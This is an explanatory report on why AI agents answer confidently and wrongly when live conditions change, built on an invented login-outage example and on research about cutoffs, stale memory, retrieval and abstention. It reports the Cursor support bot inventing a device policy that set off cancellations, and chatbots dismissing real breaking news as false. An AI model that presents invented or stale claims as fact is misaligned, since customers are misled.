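# Why AI agents give confident wrong answers when live conditions change

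## What goes wrong, and the terms needed to describe it

An AI agent that answers questions about a running service can give a fluent but wrong answer because the service has changed since the model learned about it, or since anyone last updated the information the model works from. The same answer may have been right an hour earlier. Researchers study parts of the problem under separate names (outdated knowledge, stale memory, distribution shift). Companies that use AI on their support desks face all of these problems at once when something breaks.

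The rest of this report uses an invented example. A company has an AI agent that answers support messages for its online service. In a normal hour, the agent receives 20 messages from users who cannot log in. In 19 of them (95%), the cause is on the user's side, usually a forgotten or mistyped password, so a password reset is sensible first advice. The login system is down in 1% of hours. During an outage, the agent receives these messages at a rate of 2,000 an hour, nearly all of them because of the outage, but it keeps telling people to reset their passwords.

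Over 100 hours, the 99 normal hours bring 99 × 20 = 1,980 login messages and the one outage hour brings 2,000. An agent that is wrong only during the outage looks fine in 99 hours out of 100, but it gives bad advice to about half the people who write to it about a login.

### What the agent has to go on

In this report, an *agent* is a language model that can use tools, look things up and take actions over several steps. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model. In each pass through the loop, the model writes a request, such as one to look up a customer's account. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. A *tool* is any function that developers make available in this way, whether it reads information,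 such as the account record, or takes an action, such as sending a reset link.

*Context* is everything the model receives when it answers: instructions, conversation, retrieved documents and tool results. The model can use only this and what it learned in training. In the login example, the context might hold the company's instructions, one customer's message and a help article about passwords. It does not hold the other 1,999 messages, because each conversation has its own context. The model therefore can't detect the clearest sign of the outage, a hundredfold jump in complaints, unless someone adds the count to its context.

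*Retrieval* means fetching documents and placing them in the context before the model answers. Anthropic describes two ways of doing this. In the first, a search runs over an index before the model starts. In the second, which Anthropic calls "just in time", the agent keeps file paths, stored queries or links and uses tools to load the data as needed. This is slower but avoids relying on an out-of-date index. Neither method helps much in the example, because even the newest copy of the help article on passwords contains nothing about the outage.

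*Live conditions* are facts about the world or a service that hold at the moment of answering and may have changed since training or since the last check. For a software service, they show up in *telemetry*, the metrics, logs and traces that a running system produces about its state. Metrics are numbers tracked over time, such as failed logins per minute. Logs record single events, and traces follow one request through the system's components. Engineers search telemetry for the *root cause* of an incident, the upstream fault that set it off (an expired certificate, perhaps), as distinct from symptoms such as the 2,000 messages. The support agent in the example has no access to telemetry.

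### Three gaps between the fact and the answer

An agent can lack a current fact because the fact arose after training, because it exists somewhere but never reached the agent's context, or because the context holds an older version of it.

The *training cutoff* is the date after which nothing entered the model's training data. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on September 1, 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same month for all four models in its line-up. So even a very new model is months behind. Even if developers made that lag much shorter, the training data would not include an outage that began at nine this morning.

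The cutoff is also less precise than it looks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data but February 2025 as the "reliable" cutoff, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. *Effective* cutoffs can differ drastically from the reported ones, according to *Dated Data* (2024), partly because web crawls carry old copies of pages under a new date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested each model with 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for every week, and looked for the date at which the quality of the answers dropped. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, quality dropped in September 2023, whereas OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model, when asked, gave September 2021.

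The prompt told the models to write "I don't know" when they did not know the answer, but past that boundary they differed widely in how often they did so. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95.1% of the questions about events after its last drop, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32.2%. Declining to answer because the information or the confidence is too weak is called *abstention*. The drawback is that Claude Sonnet 4 also abstained on 28.7% of the questions from the period it knew best. These models date from 2025, so the percentages will have changed.

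Unlike a quiz question about last month's news, a login complaint does not appear to concern anything recent. Another test by Pęzik and colleagues comes closer to this case. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in factory workers called for intervention. Nothing in the question indicated that the answer might have changed. The European Union had made exactly that value its limit in February 2024, some months after the model's likely cutoff, but the model answered from older, laxer American limits and showed no sign of doubt.

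A more common problem, and probably the main one in outages, is that the relevant facts exist but never reach the agent's context. Ten minutes into the login failure, the company's engineers and anyone who reads the status page know about it, but nothing in the agent's context mentions it. The agent therefore lacks *sufficient context*, which is context that contains enough information to answer the question definitely. This is hard for the agent to detect, because the help article does explain how to get back into an account, though for people with a different problem. Salesforce's *Understand Why an Agent Can Be Confidently Wrong*, a training unit for the company's customers, describes a similar case in which a retailer's agent refers to the wrong order. Guest purchases had split one customer's history across duplicate records, and the agent had retrieved only part of the existing data.

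A fact can also expire after it reaches the agent's context. Suppose the agent checked the service at 8:50 and the tool returned "all systems operational". The outage began at 9:00 and a customer writes at 9:20. The context now contains evidence for the wrong answer, which is arguably worse than containing none. Agents that keep notes between conversations are especially prone to this problem. Better search does not solve it because, according to *PACMI* (2026), a stale memory can remain highly relevant to the question, so the agent still retrieves it.

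*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice such expiry. Each of its 400 scenarios pairs a stored belief with later evidence that it no longer holds. The questions test whether the model detects the change, resists a question that presupposes the old state, and acts on the new state unprompted. Models often accepted the outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. A customer who writes "my password has stopped working" makes a similar assumption. However, the scenarios concern everyday facts about a user, not the state of a service, so they show the weakness but don't measure how often it would cause wrong answers on a support desk.

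The login agent lacks what human-factors research, the study of people operating complex equipment, calls *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley defined the term in a 1995 paper in the journal *Human Factors*. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives the three parts of her definition as perception of the elements in the environment within a span of time and space, comprehension of what they mean, and projection of their likely future status. On the support desk, perception would be noticing that failed logins have shot up. Comprehension would be understanding that one fault caused them rather than 2,000 forgotten passwords, and projection would be seeing that no reset will work until the engineers have finished. The login agent fails at perception. A status message would fix that, but the agent would still have to connect the message with the complaint it is handling.

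### Unfamiliar questions, and familiar ones with a new answer

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. It comes in two kinds that matter here, and a line of probability separates them. Let X be the input and y the right answer. The chance of meeting a given pair is

P(X, y) = P(y | X) × P(X),

that is, how common the input is, times how likely the answer is given that input. Either factor can change. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting such changes, speaks of data drift when P(X) changes and of concept drift when P(y | X) does, with or without a change in P(X). Other writers use other words, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) records that some treat "concept drift" and "dataset shift" as synonyms while others make one a part of the other. The names here are *covariate shift* for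 unfamiliar inputs whose right answers still follow the old rule, and *concept shift* for familiar inputs whose right answer has changed.

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) illustrates covariate shift with a business that makes predictions from socio-economic data while the make-up of its customer base changes. A support agent would face covariate shift if customers started writing in a language that was rare in its training data. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) illustrates concept shift with a borrower whose risk changes when the loan's interest rate does, even though the information on the application form stays the same.

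The login message is a case of concept shift, where X is "I cannot log in" and y is the cause. Given that message, the probability that the cause lies with the user is 0.95 in a normal hour and close to zero during the outage, even though the words are the same. P(X) also changes, because login complaints now make up a much larger share of messages, but only a system that counts messages could detect this.

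A statistician might classify the outage differently. The fault causes the complaint, and people locked out by an outage write much the same complaints as people who have forgotten their passwords. The outage changes how common each cause is. Under the stricter scheme in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), that would be a *prior probability shift*. The distinction makes little difference to the agent, because the same complaint now has a different most likely cause. The wider definition in *Frouros*, any change in P(y | X), covers this case and is the one to keep in mind.

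Software can flag a strange input by comparing it with past inputs. Concept shift is harder to detect this way because the message looks like earlier ones where a reset fixed the problem, and the more closely the agent examines it, the stronger the resemblance appears.

Phone customers in the United States experienced a version of this problem, with no AI involved, on January 14, 2026. During a large outage on Verizon's network, phones stayed in "SOS" or "no signal" mode throughout (Fortune, 2026). At 10:15 p.m. Eastern time, Verizon (2026) announced that it had resolved the outage and encouraged anyone who still had trouble to restart their device. This was good advice for a customer with no signal at 10:20, but restarting would presumably have done nothing at 8:00, when the network was still down.

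### Errors that a missing fact explains, and errors that it does not

An *unknown-context error* is a wrong answer that would have been reasonable if a live condition the agent had not seen had been different. The password advice is an example, because a competent human would have given it if there had been no outage. The agent must also have had grounds to expect the conditions that would make its answer reasonable, since any answer is reasonable in some imaginable world. Here the agent had grounds to expect no outage, because most hours have none and its instructions and help articles were written on that assumption.

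In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, were logged out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that a support bot signing itself "Sam" said this was expected behaviour under a new login policy, but no such policy existed. The logouts appear to have come from a race condition (a timing fault between processes) on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which carried The Register's report.

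The bot had no information about the bug, but its reply would have been false even without the bug, because the company allowed use on several machines all along. This is an *invention*, meaning content that no missing fact explains, and it is what people usually mean by "hallucination." A notice about the bug might well have kept the bot from making up a policy, so live information may prevent some inventions as well, though nobody tested this on Cursor's bot.

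In a *failure of skill*, the needed fact is in the context, current and legible, but the model still gets the answer wrong. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) document one variety in *When Context Changes*. They gave models conversations and agent logs in which a value changes partway through, and found that even frontier reasoning models can fail to recover the current one. Models sometimes answered with an old value, which the researchers call "stale binding". In open models, probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) could still recover the updated value when the model gave the outdated one, so the model had the information but failed to select it. To the customer, this looks the same as an agent that had only the old value, and only inspecting the context can distinguish the two.

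Sorting wrong answers by cause shows which fixes are worthwhile, and Salesforce points out that treating them all alike wastes effort. For the login agent, the direct fix is a *context feed*, a maintained channel that puts current facts, such as open incidents, into its context. A feed would do little for a model that overlooks facts already in its context. Where no feed exists or the feed has failed, the agent depends heavily on *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right, and on *escalation*, passing a decision to a person instead of acting on it. The agent also needs a *fallback*, something to do when it can neither decide safely nor reach anyone, which may happen quite soon when 2,000 people write in within an hour.

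## Why a model assumes that conditions are normal

The login agent does not know the state of the service, but it can still answer a message by treating it as an average one, sent under average conditions. Write s for the state of the service, which is either normal or an outage, and keep X for the message and y for its cause. Probability theory then gives

P(y | X) = Σₛ P(y | X, s) × P(s | X).

This is the chance of a cause averaged over the states, with each state weighted by its probability given the message. Nobody has to program this average into a language model. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to the text that actually comes next in a large collection of documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats this as fitting the distribution of responses given a prompt. The best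 possible fit gives probabilities that match the frequencies in the training text. When the prompt does not mention the state s, those frequencies mix all the states.

### The weight of the usual state

Suppose the agent weights the two states by the share of hours each takes up. With the figures from the example, and the near-zero share of user-side causes during an outage rounded to zero, the average is

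0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0 ≈ 0.94.

An agent with these weights would put the chance of a user-side cause at 94%. It would normally give the customer only the most probable explanation, so it would tell them to reset their password without mentioning the 6% chance of another cause.

However, this formula should weight by messages rather than hours, because P(s | X) is the chance of an outage *given that a login message has come in*. Most hours have no outage, but few login messages come in during those hours. Of the 3,980 login messages in 100 hours, 2,000 arrive in the single outage hour, so the chance is about 50%.

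| | 99 normal hours | 1 outage hour | All 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login messages | 1,980 | 2,000 | 3,980 |
| Messages with a user-side cause | 1,881 | 0 | 1,881 |
| How often blaming the user's side is right, averaged over messages | 95% | 0% | 47% |
| The same, averaged over hours | 95% | 0% | 94% |

An agent that always blames the user's side is therefore right 94% of the time when averaged over hours, but 47% of the time when averaged over messages. A manager who checks the agent's accuracy once an hour would see roughly 94%, even though customers get correct answers to only 47% of their messages.

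A model that had learned how common each cause of login trouble is at this company would suspect an outage slightly more often than a forgotten password. The login agent does not, probably because it learned about login trouble from manuals, help pages and forum answers, which mostly cover recurring problems. The company then gave it an article about passwords, while the outage complaints stayed in a private support queue.

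Training the model on the company's own messages could correct the weights, but this would help less than one might expect, because the correct average of 47% does not describe any hour. The true figure is either 95% or about zero. An agent that announced an outage to everyone would be right for 2,000 of the 3,980 messages, or 50%, and would raise false alarms in 99 hours out of 100. An agent that knew whether there was an outage could blame the user's side in normal hours and the service during the outage. It would be right for 1,881 + 2,000 = 3,881 messages, or 97.5%. Knowing whether there is an outage would therefore raise accuracy by about 50 percentage points, but the text of a single message does not contain that information.

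### Why a test on ordinary hours misses the problem

Before releasing the agent, the company would presumably test it on past messages. If these all come from ordinary hours, the agent scores 95%, but that score is accurate only for such hours.

Picking the hours at random is not much safer. The chance that n randomly chosen hours include no outage is 0.99ⁿ, which is 79% for 24 hours and 37% for 100. A continuous stretch, such as last week, is more likely to miss every outage than the same number of random hours, because outage hours tend to come in runs.

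Even a test that includes the outage can miss the model's errors during it. If the company averages hourly scores, the outage lowers the result only from 95% to 94%, which looks like noise. If someone removes duplicates from the test set, 2,000 nearly identical complaints may shrink to a handful. If the answer key contains the standard advice for each type of message rather than the cause that engineers later found, advice to reset a password counts as correct even during the outage. A random sample of messages from the full log, labeled with the true causes, would expose the problem, and so would separate scores for normal hours and outages.

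### Why detectors of unusual input miss it too

A model's confidence may not fall when conditions change. Research on image classifiers gives one reason, but that reason applies to strange inputs, which the outage message is not.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the classical result. A ReLU network consists of layers of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the score for every class is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant (an affine function).

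Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Beyond some point, αx stays in one region for good. The scores there grow or shrink in proportion to α, so the gap between the highest score and the others widens without limit. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the leading class ends up with nearly all the probability. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost every x and every ε > 0, however small, some α and some class k exist for which

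(confidence in class k at input αx) ≥ 1 − ε.

The theorem requires a piecewise affine network, such as a ReLU network, in which no two classes have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues consider the requirement about weights very weak. Inputs must also be able to grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats this restriction.

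In practice, the effect also appeared within the valid range of pixel values. Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values in images of random noise until ordinary classifiers were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, each of their four ordinary networks was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

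The theorem shows that a network can be highly confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. It does not prove this for language models, because the piecewise affine description does not fit them. Their inputs come from a fixed vocabulary, and their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another.

Hein and colleagues also proved that another design, the radial basis function network, assigns almost equal confidence to every class when an input is far from all the training examples. This would not help the login agent, because the outage message is not far from the training examples.

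Their experiments show that unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. They used the classifier's confidence as a detector and set the threshold so that it accepted 95% of genuine digits. With ordinary training, the detector also accepted 0.3% of greyscale photographs and 37% of images from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. The researchers then trained the network to be unsure about noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. The share of photographs it accepted fell to zero, but the share of EMNIST images fell only to 31%. The contrast was larger for a network trained on a set of small colour photographs. This training cut its acceptance of house-number images from 78% to 12%, but its acceptance of a second, similar set of photographs stayed at about 71%.

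A detector of this kind cannot distinguish an outage message from an ordinary login message with the same words, because it computes a score from the input alone and compares it with a threshold. If the company sets the threshold to flag 5% of ordinary login messages, the detector flags one message in a normal hour and 100 in the outage hour. The number rises only because there are 100 times as many messages, so counting them would have given the same warning. Some customers will write something more revealing ("nobody in my office can get in"), and a detector might catch those messages.

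### Why models guess when they could abstain

The agent could still reply that it does not know whether the service is working. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that developers train and test models in ways that discourage such answers.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" bases its account of pretraining on the idea that a model cannot reliably write valid answers unless it can, in effect, tell valid answers from invalid ones. The paper proves that a model's error rate when generating answers is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid. When facts follow no pattern, as with the birthdays of little-known people, a classifier has no basis for telling true statements from false ones. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, a *base model* (a model straight out of pretraining) should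 give false answers on at least about 20% of birthday facts, even if the training data contain no mistakes.

The result does not make false answers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to every other question and never make anything up. But pretraining rewards imitating the training text, and such a system would imitate it poorly.

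*Post-training* is the later stage, in which developers turn the base model into an assistant. Developers compare models using standard tests called *benchmarks*, most of which award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. They argue that developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are training them to guess.

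The proposed remedy is to put a confidence threshold t into the instructions for each question and to penalise mistakes accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model that is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, apparently a slip.) Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

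This rule would not have stopped the login agent. With t = 0.9 and a confidence of 94%, answering has an average value of 0.94 − 0.06 × 9 = 0.40 points, so the agent should recommend the reset. In the 99 normal hours it would earn 1,881 − 99 × 9 = 990 points. In the outage hour it would lose 2,000 × 9 = 18,000. A test that included the outage would record this loss, but the agent could not avoid it by following the rule, because its confidence would be the same in both states. If the company raised t above 95%, the agent would abstain during the outage and in every normal hour.

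Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit under the heading "Latent context", where they state that their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response. In their example, a user asks a question about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers for mobile phones. An outage that appears nowhere in the prompt also falls outside their definition. Their theory therefore explains why a model fills a gap it could have recognised, but explains much less about a gap that nothing in the prompt reveals.

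Later papers have tended to extend the argument rather than dispute it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies it to the feedback that developers use in post-training. The people who rate answers often prefer fluent, confident ones, and a *reward model*, a program trained to predict their ratings, learns the same preference. A plausible fabrication can then score higher than an admission of ignorance, even without a benchmark. The paper describes the same problem when developers use one language model to grade another. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, also links fabrication to training that encourages models to answer when they are uncertain. According to the paper, models fabricate most about things that are rare in their training data. Login trouble is common, which is another reason to look for a separate explanation of the password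 advice.

The evidence for the incentive argument is mainly theoretical. Kalai and colleagues did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how often they guessed. Pęzik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained about three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B on events too recent for it to know, even though the developers of both models presumably cared about the same well-known benchmarks. The incentive may well be real, but developers can evidently resist it to some extent.

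Kalai and colleagues also warn that search does not remove the incentive to guess. If a search is inconclusive, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still favours a guess.

### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, Cursor's support bot told users that their unexpected logouts were due to company policy. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, quotes its explanation that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The bot could have recognised a gap in its information. If it had found no such policy in the company's documents, it could have answered that it did not know why the logouts were happening.

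In the Reddit reply that NDTV reproduces, Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, wrote that the company had released a change to improve the security of sessions (the periods for which a user stays logged in) and was investigating whether this had caused "problems with session invalidation". According to eWeek, Truell later confirmed that the security update had caused the logouts, and the company fixed the problem.

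Users' reports fit this explanation. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, one user described a single login that opened more than ten sessions and logged out a second device. Another found that this happened in version 0.48.9 but not in 0.48.7. The timing fault mentioned earlier could be how the security change caused the problem, though Truell did not discuss that in his first statement.

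Averaging plausibly explains why the bot gave this answer, though this is an inference. Many software subscriptions limit the number of devices, so a device limit is a reasonable guess when a customer of an unspecified company gets logged out on switching machines. That guess averages over companies as well as over time, and Cursor's device policy was not typical. A support worker who knew that Cursor had just changed its session security would have suspected that change first.

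The case also shows how poorly benchmark scores can reflect the harm a mistake does in use. An invented policy scores no worse than "I don't know" on a test that gives no points for either. Goldman reported that the invented policy at Cursor set off a wave of cancellations. According to Fisher, the company issued a correction three hours after the user's post.

### The decision to search

An agent with a search tool does not have to rely on what was usually true in the past. But the agent, or the software around it, must decide to search before anyone has checked whether something has changed.

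Early on Saturday, January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country, as The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reported. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked several AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* includes long excerpts from Wired's article.

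ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity also rejected the premise and described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that Claude and Google's Gemini did not make this mistake, presumably because they searched.

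The training cutoff explains only part of the difference. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (CJR, 2026), from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, gives September 2024 as the cutoff for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT searches the web inconsistently.

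Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, had already received a correct answer a couple of hours after Wired's test and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem. He thinks the deeper cause of such errors is that language models learn correlations between words and lack a stable model of the world that they can revise. The tests do not show which explanation is right. A patch, a different routing decision or the much larger number of news reports available by then could have produced the better answer. But Marcus's general diagnosis does not explain why some services got the news right on the same morning, whereas a difference in searching would.

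Services do not search for every question because searching takes time and computing power. CJR describes automated routing systems that decide from the wording and context of a question whether to use additional tools. The companies do not disclose how these work. A simplified version of the decision is to search when

q × B > c,

where q is the chance that current information would change the answer, B is the benefit of correcting it and c is the cost of searching. The difficulty lies in q, which the system has to estimate without knowing the state of the world. It therefore has to fall back on past questions, and the usual state dominates again. False stories about dramatic events are common and the overnight capture of a president is rare, so a system might reasonably expect the user to be mistaken.

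Something like this may have happened at Perplexity. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which, in CJR's reading, led it to devote fewer resources to the answer. The system did react to an unusual question, but it did so by checking less, even though the question needed more checking.

The question also contained the news. ChatGPT and Perplexity rejected a user's correct assumption, whereas models in the *STALE* tests often accepted an outdated one. A tendency to agree with the user cannot explain both results, but in both cases the systems favored the older state of affairs.

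Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff. CJR disagrees and calls the failure a product defect, arguing that a company that advertises live search should be held to that claim. CJR's description seems to fit ChatGPT's answer better, since the same service could find the facts once it searched.

These were single questions to free services, and the answers may have differed between users. Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok a set of questions about the capture and reported on January 5 that most of them answered accurately. There seems to be no comparable test of newer models on an event only hours old, so how often they would repeat the error is unknown.

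The login agent would face the same decision if the company gave it a tool for checking the service's status. If q is 1%, the share of hours with an outage, a check is worthwhile only if correcting an answer is worth more than 100 times the effort of checking. If q is 50%, the share of login messages that arrive during an outage, a correction only has to be worth about twice the effort. A status check takes so little effort that it might be worthwhile even at 1%. But if the developers tune the decision only on hours without an outage, a check never changes the answer, the estimate of q falls to zero, and the agent learns to skip the check.

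## How missing, partial and outdated information turns into a definite answer

Even if the login agent decides to search, a current fact can get lost at any of four steps on its way to the reply. The agent writes a query, a search program ranks the documents, software puts the top few into the context, and the model writes an answer from what it receives.

### Where a current fact gets lost

The agent usually bases its search query on the complaint. If a customer writes "I can't log in", the agent searches for "cannot log in", which describes the symptom but not the state of the service. Suppose an engineer posted a note at 9:05 titled "Elevated errors on auth-gateway". The note explains the complaint but shares almost no words with it.

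Ranking adds to the problem. Many search programs use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. For a query q and a document d, a common score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|).

This formula doesn't use the date. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) describes ranking by meaning alone as typical. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a small example in which a company changes a policy from "30 days" to "60 days". The old and new versions get nearly the same score for a question about the policy, so the search may well put the old one first.

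*NuggetIndex* (2026) compares its own method with some simple ways of adding time to a search. One admits only documents from a chosen period. Another indexes only the latest version of each document, which would not help the login agent, because the help article on passwords is already the latest version. A third lowers each score with age:

s′ = s × exp(−λ(t − t_doc)),

where t is the time of the question, t_doc is the document's date and λ sets the speed of the decay. Suppose the help article scores 0.9 and is a year old, while the engineer's note scores 0.6 and is 20 minutes old. The note comes first if scores halve every 20 months or faster. At that rate, a three-year-old article whose advice is still good keeps only about 30% of its score. If someone corrected a typo in the help article yesterday, its date is new and it beats the note again. And once the engineers have fixed the fault,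 the note stays near the top because it is still recent, which is one reason to give such notes an expiry date.

The newest document is sometimes the wrong one. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a developer asks how stable a function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript. An ordinary search also returns documentation for versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2, and the documentation for 16.20.2 marks the function as deprecated. On a test of questions about document versions, ordinary search led to 58% correct answers and VersionRAG's version-aware search to 90%, according to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

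Methods like these need dates, which are harder to extract from documents that don't state when they took effect. Regulations often state this, but internal wiki pages presumably do so less often. *TimelyRAG* (2026) reorders search results by date, so it also depends on the first search having found the right version.

The software then passes only the top few results to the model, perhaps five, so a note ranked sixth is left out. Many systems also split long documents into passages, and the passage the model receives may not include the "last updated" line from the top of the page.

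If the current fact reaches the context, the model still has to use it. Older models often missed facts in the middle of a long text. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, from Google, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash found simple facts wherever they appeared, even when the text nearly filled the context. *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models by the software vendor Chroma, reports that reliability fell as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Both can be right, because Google's result covers only one model and one kind of question. Neither report covers the choice between an old value and a new one, where Guo and colleagues found "stale binding" errors.

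### Relevant documents that do not settle the question

The help article is relevant to the login complaint, but it contains nothing about whether the service is up. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to measure this difference between relevant and sufficient information. It defines the context for a question as sufficient if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information is insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about him taking the train from Paris to Marseille would settle it.

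A system can apply this definition while it is running, because applying it doesn't require knowing the right answer. This means a context can count as sufficient even when the answer in it is wrong, which Joren and colleagues accept deliberately. That is a serious limit for live conditions. At 9:20, the tool result from 8:50, "all systems operational", is sufficient context for the question of whether the login service works, but the answer it supports is false.

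The researchers built an automatic rater from a language model to sort questions in bulk. They first labeled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, choosing hard cases in which the context often mentioned the subject of the question without answering it. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels on 93% of the pairs when given instructions and one worked example, and on 87% without the example. The rater's prompt includes the question's date, so the rater could in principle reject an old document if the document shows its own date.

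They then applied the rater to three sets of questions:

- FreshQA, which has time-sensitive questions and web pages that people picked by hand to support the answers. The study used 452 of its questions.
- Musique, which requires combining two to four facts. The study used 500 questions.
- HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia. The study used 500 questions, with five retrieved passages for each.

The rater judged the context sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but for fewer than half of the others. Lengthening the context from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the share modestly, and extending it to 10,000 made almost no difference.

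The main comparison covered four models from 2024. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly with sufficient context and with insufficient context.

| | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% / 41.2% | 83.4% / 49.5% | 67.5% / 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% / 44.1% | 83.4% / 61.4% | 71.9% / 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% / 33.3% | 74.0% / 40.4% | 66.7% / 38.3% |
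| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% / 6.9% | 23.3% / 10.1% | 64.1% / 37.9% |

Giving the models documents also made them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's rate barely changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence. The wording of the task may also have contributed, because their printed instructions for answering from documents were to give "an accurate and concise answer", with no mention of declining.

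*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a blog post by two of the researchers, reports that Gemma, the weakest of the four models, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Secondary accounts often repeat this result. The post does not name the dataset, but the 66.1% figure fits only the paper's results for Musique. On HotpotQA, Gemma got 37.9% of the questions with insufficient context right, so it got at most 62.1% wrong. FreshQA had 102 such questions, and no number of wrong answers out of 102 rounds to 66.1%. Musique had 277, of which 183 wrong answers would be 66.1%.

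If so, the two percentages cover different sets of questions. The 10.2% is a share of all 500 Musique questions, while the 66.1% is a share of the 277 for which the documents fell short, and those may be harder. Without documents, Gemma got 51 of the 500 wrong. With documents, it got 183 of the 277 wrong, plus an unknown number of the other 223. It answered about 52 of those 223 correctly, so at most about 171 were wrong. With documents, Gemma therefore got between 36.6% and about 70.8% of all 500 questions wrong. Even the lower figure is more than three times the 10.2% it got wrong without them.

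### The cost of always abstaining

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers. The table shows that GPT-4o correctly answered 170 of the 277 Musique questions with insufficient context. Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in their slides for *Sufficient Context*.

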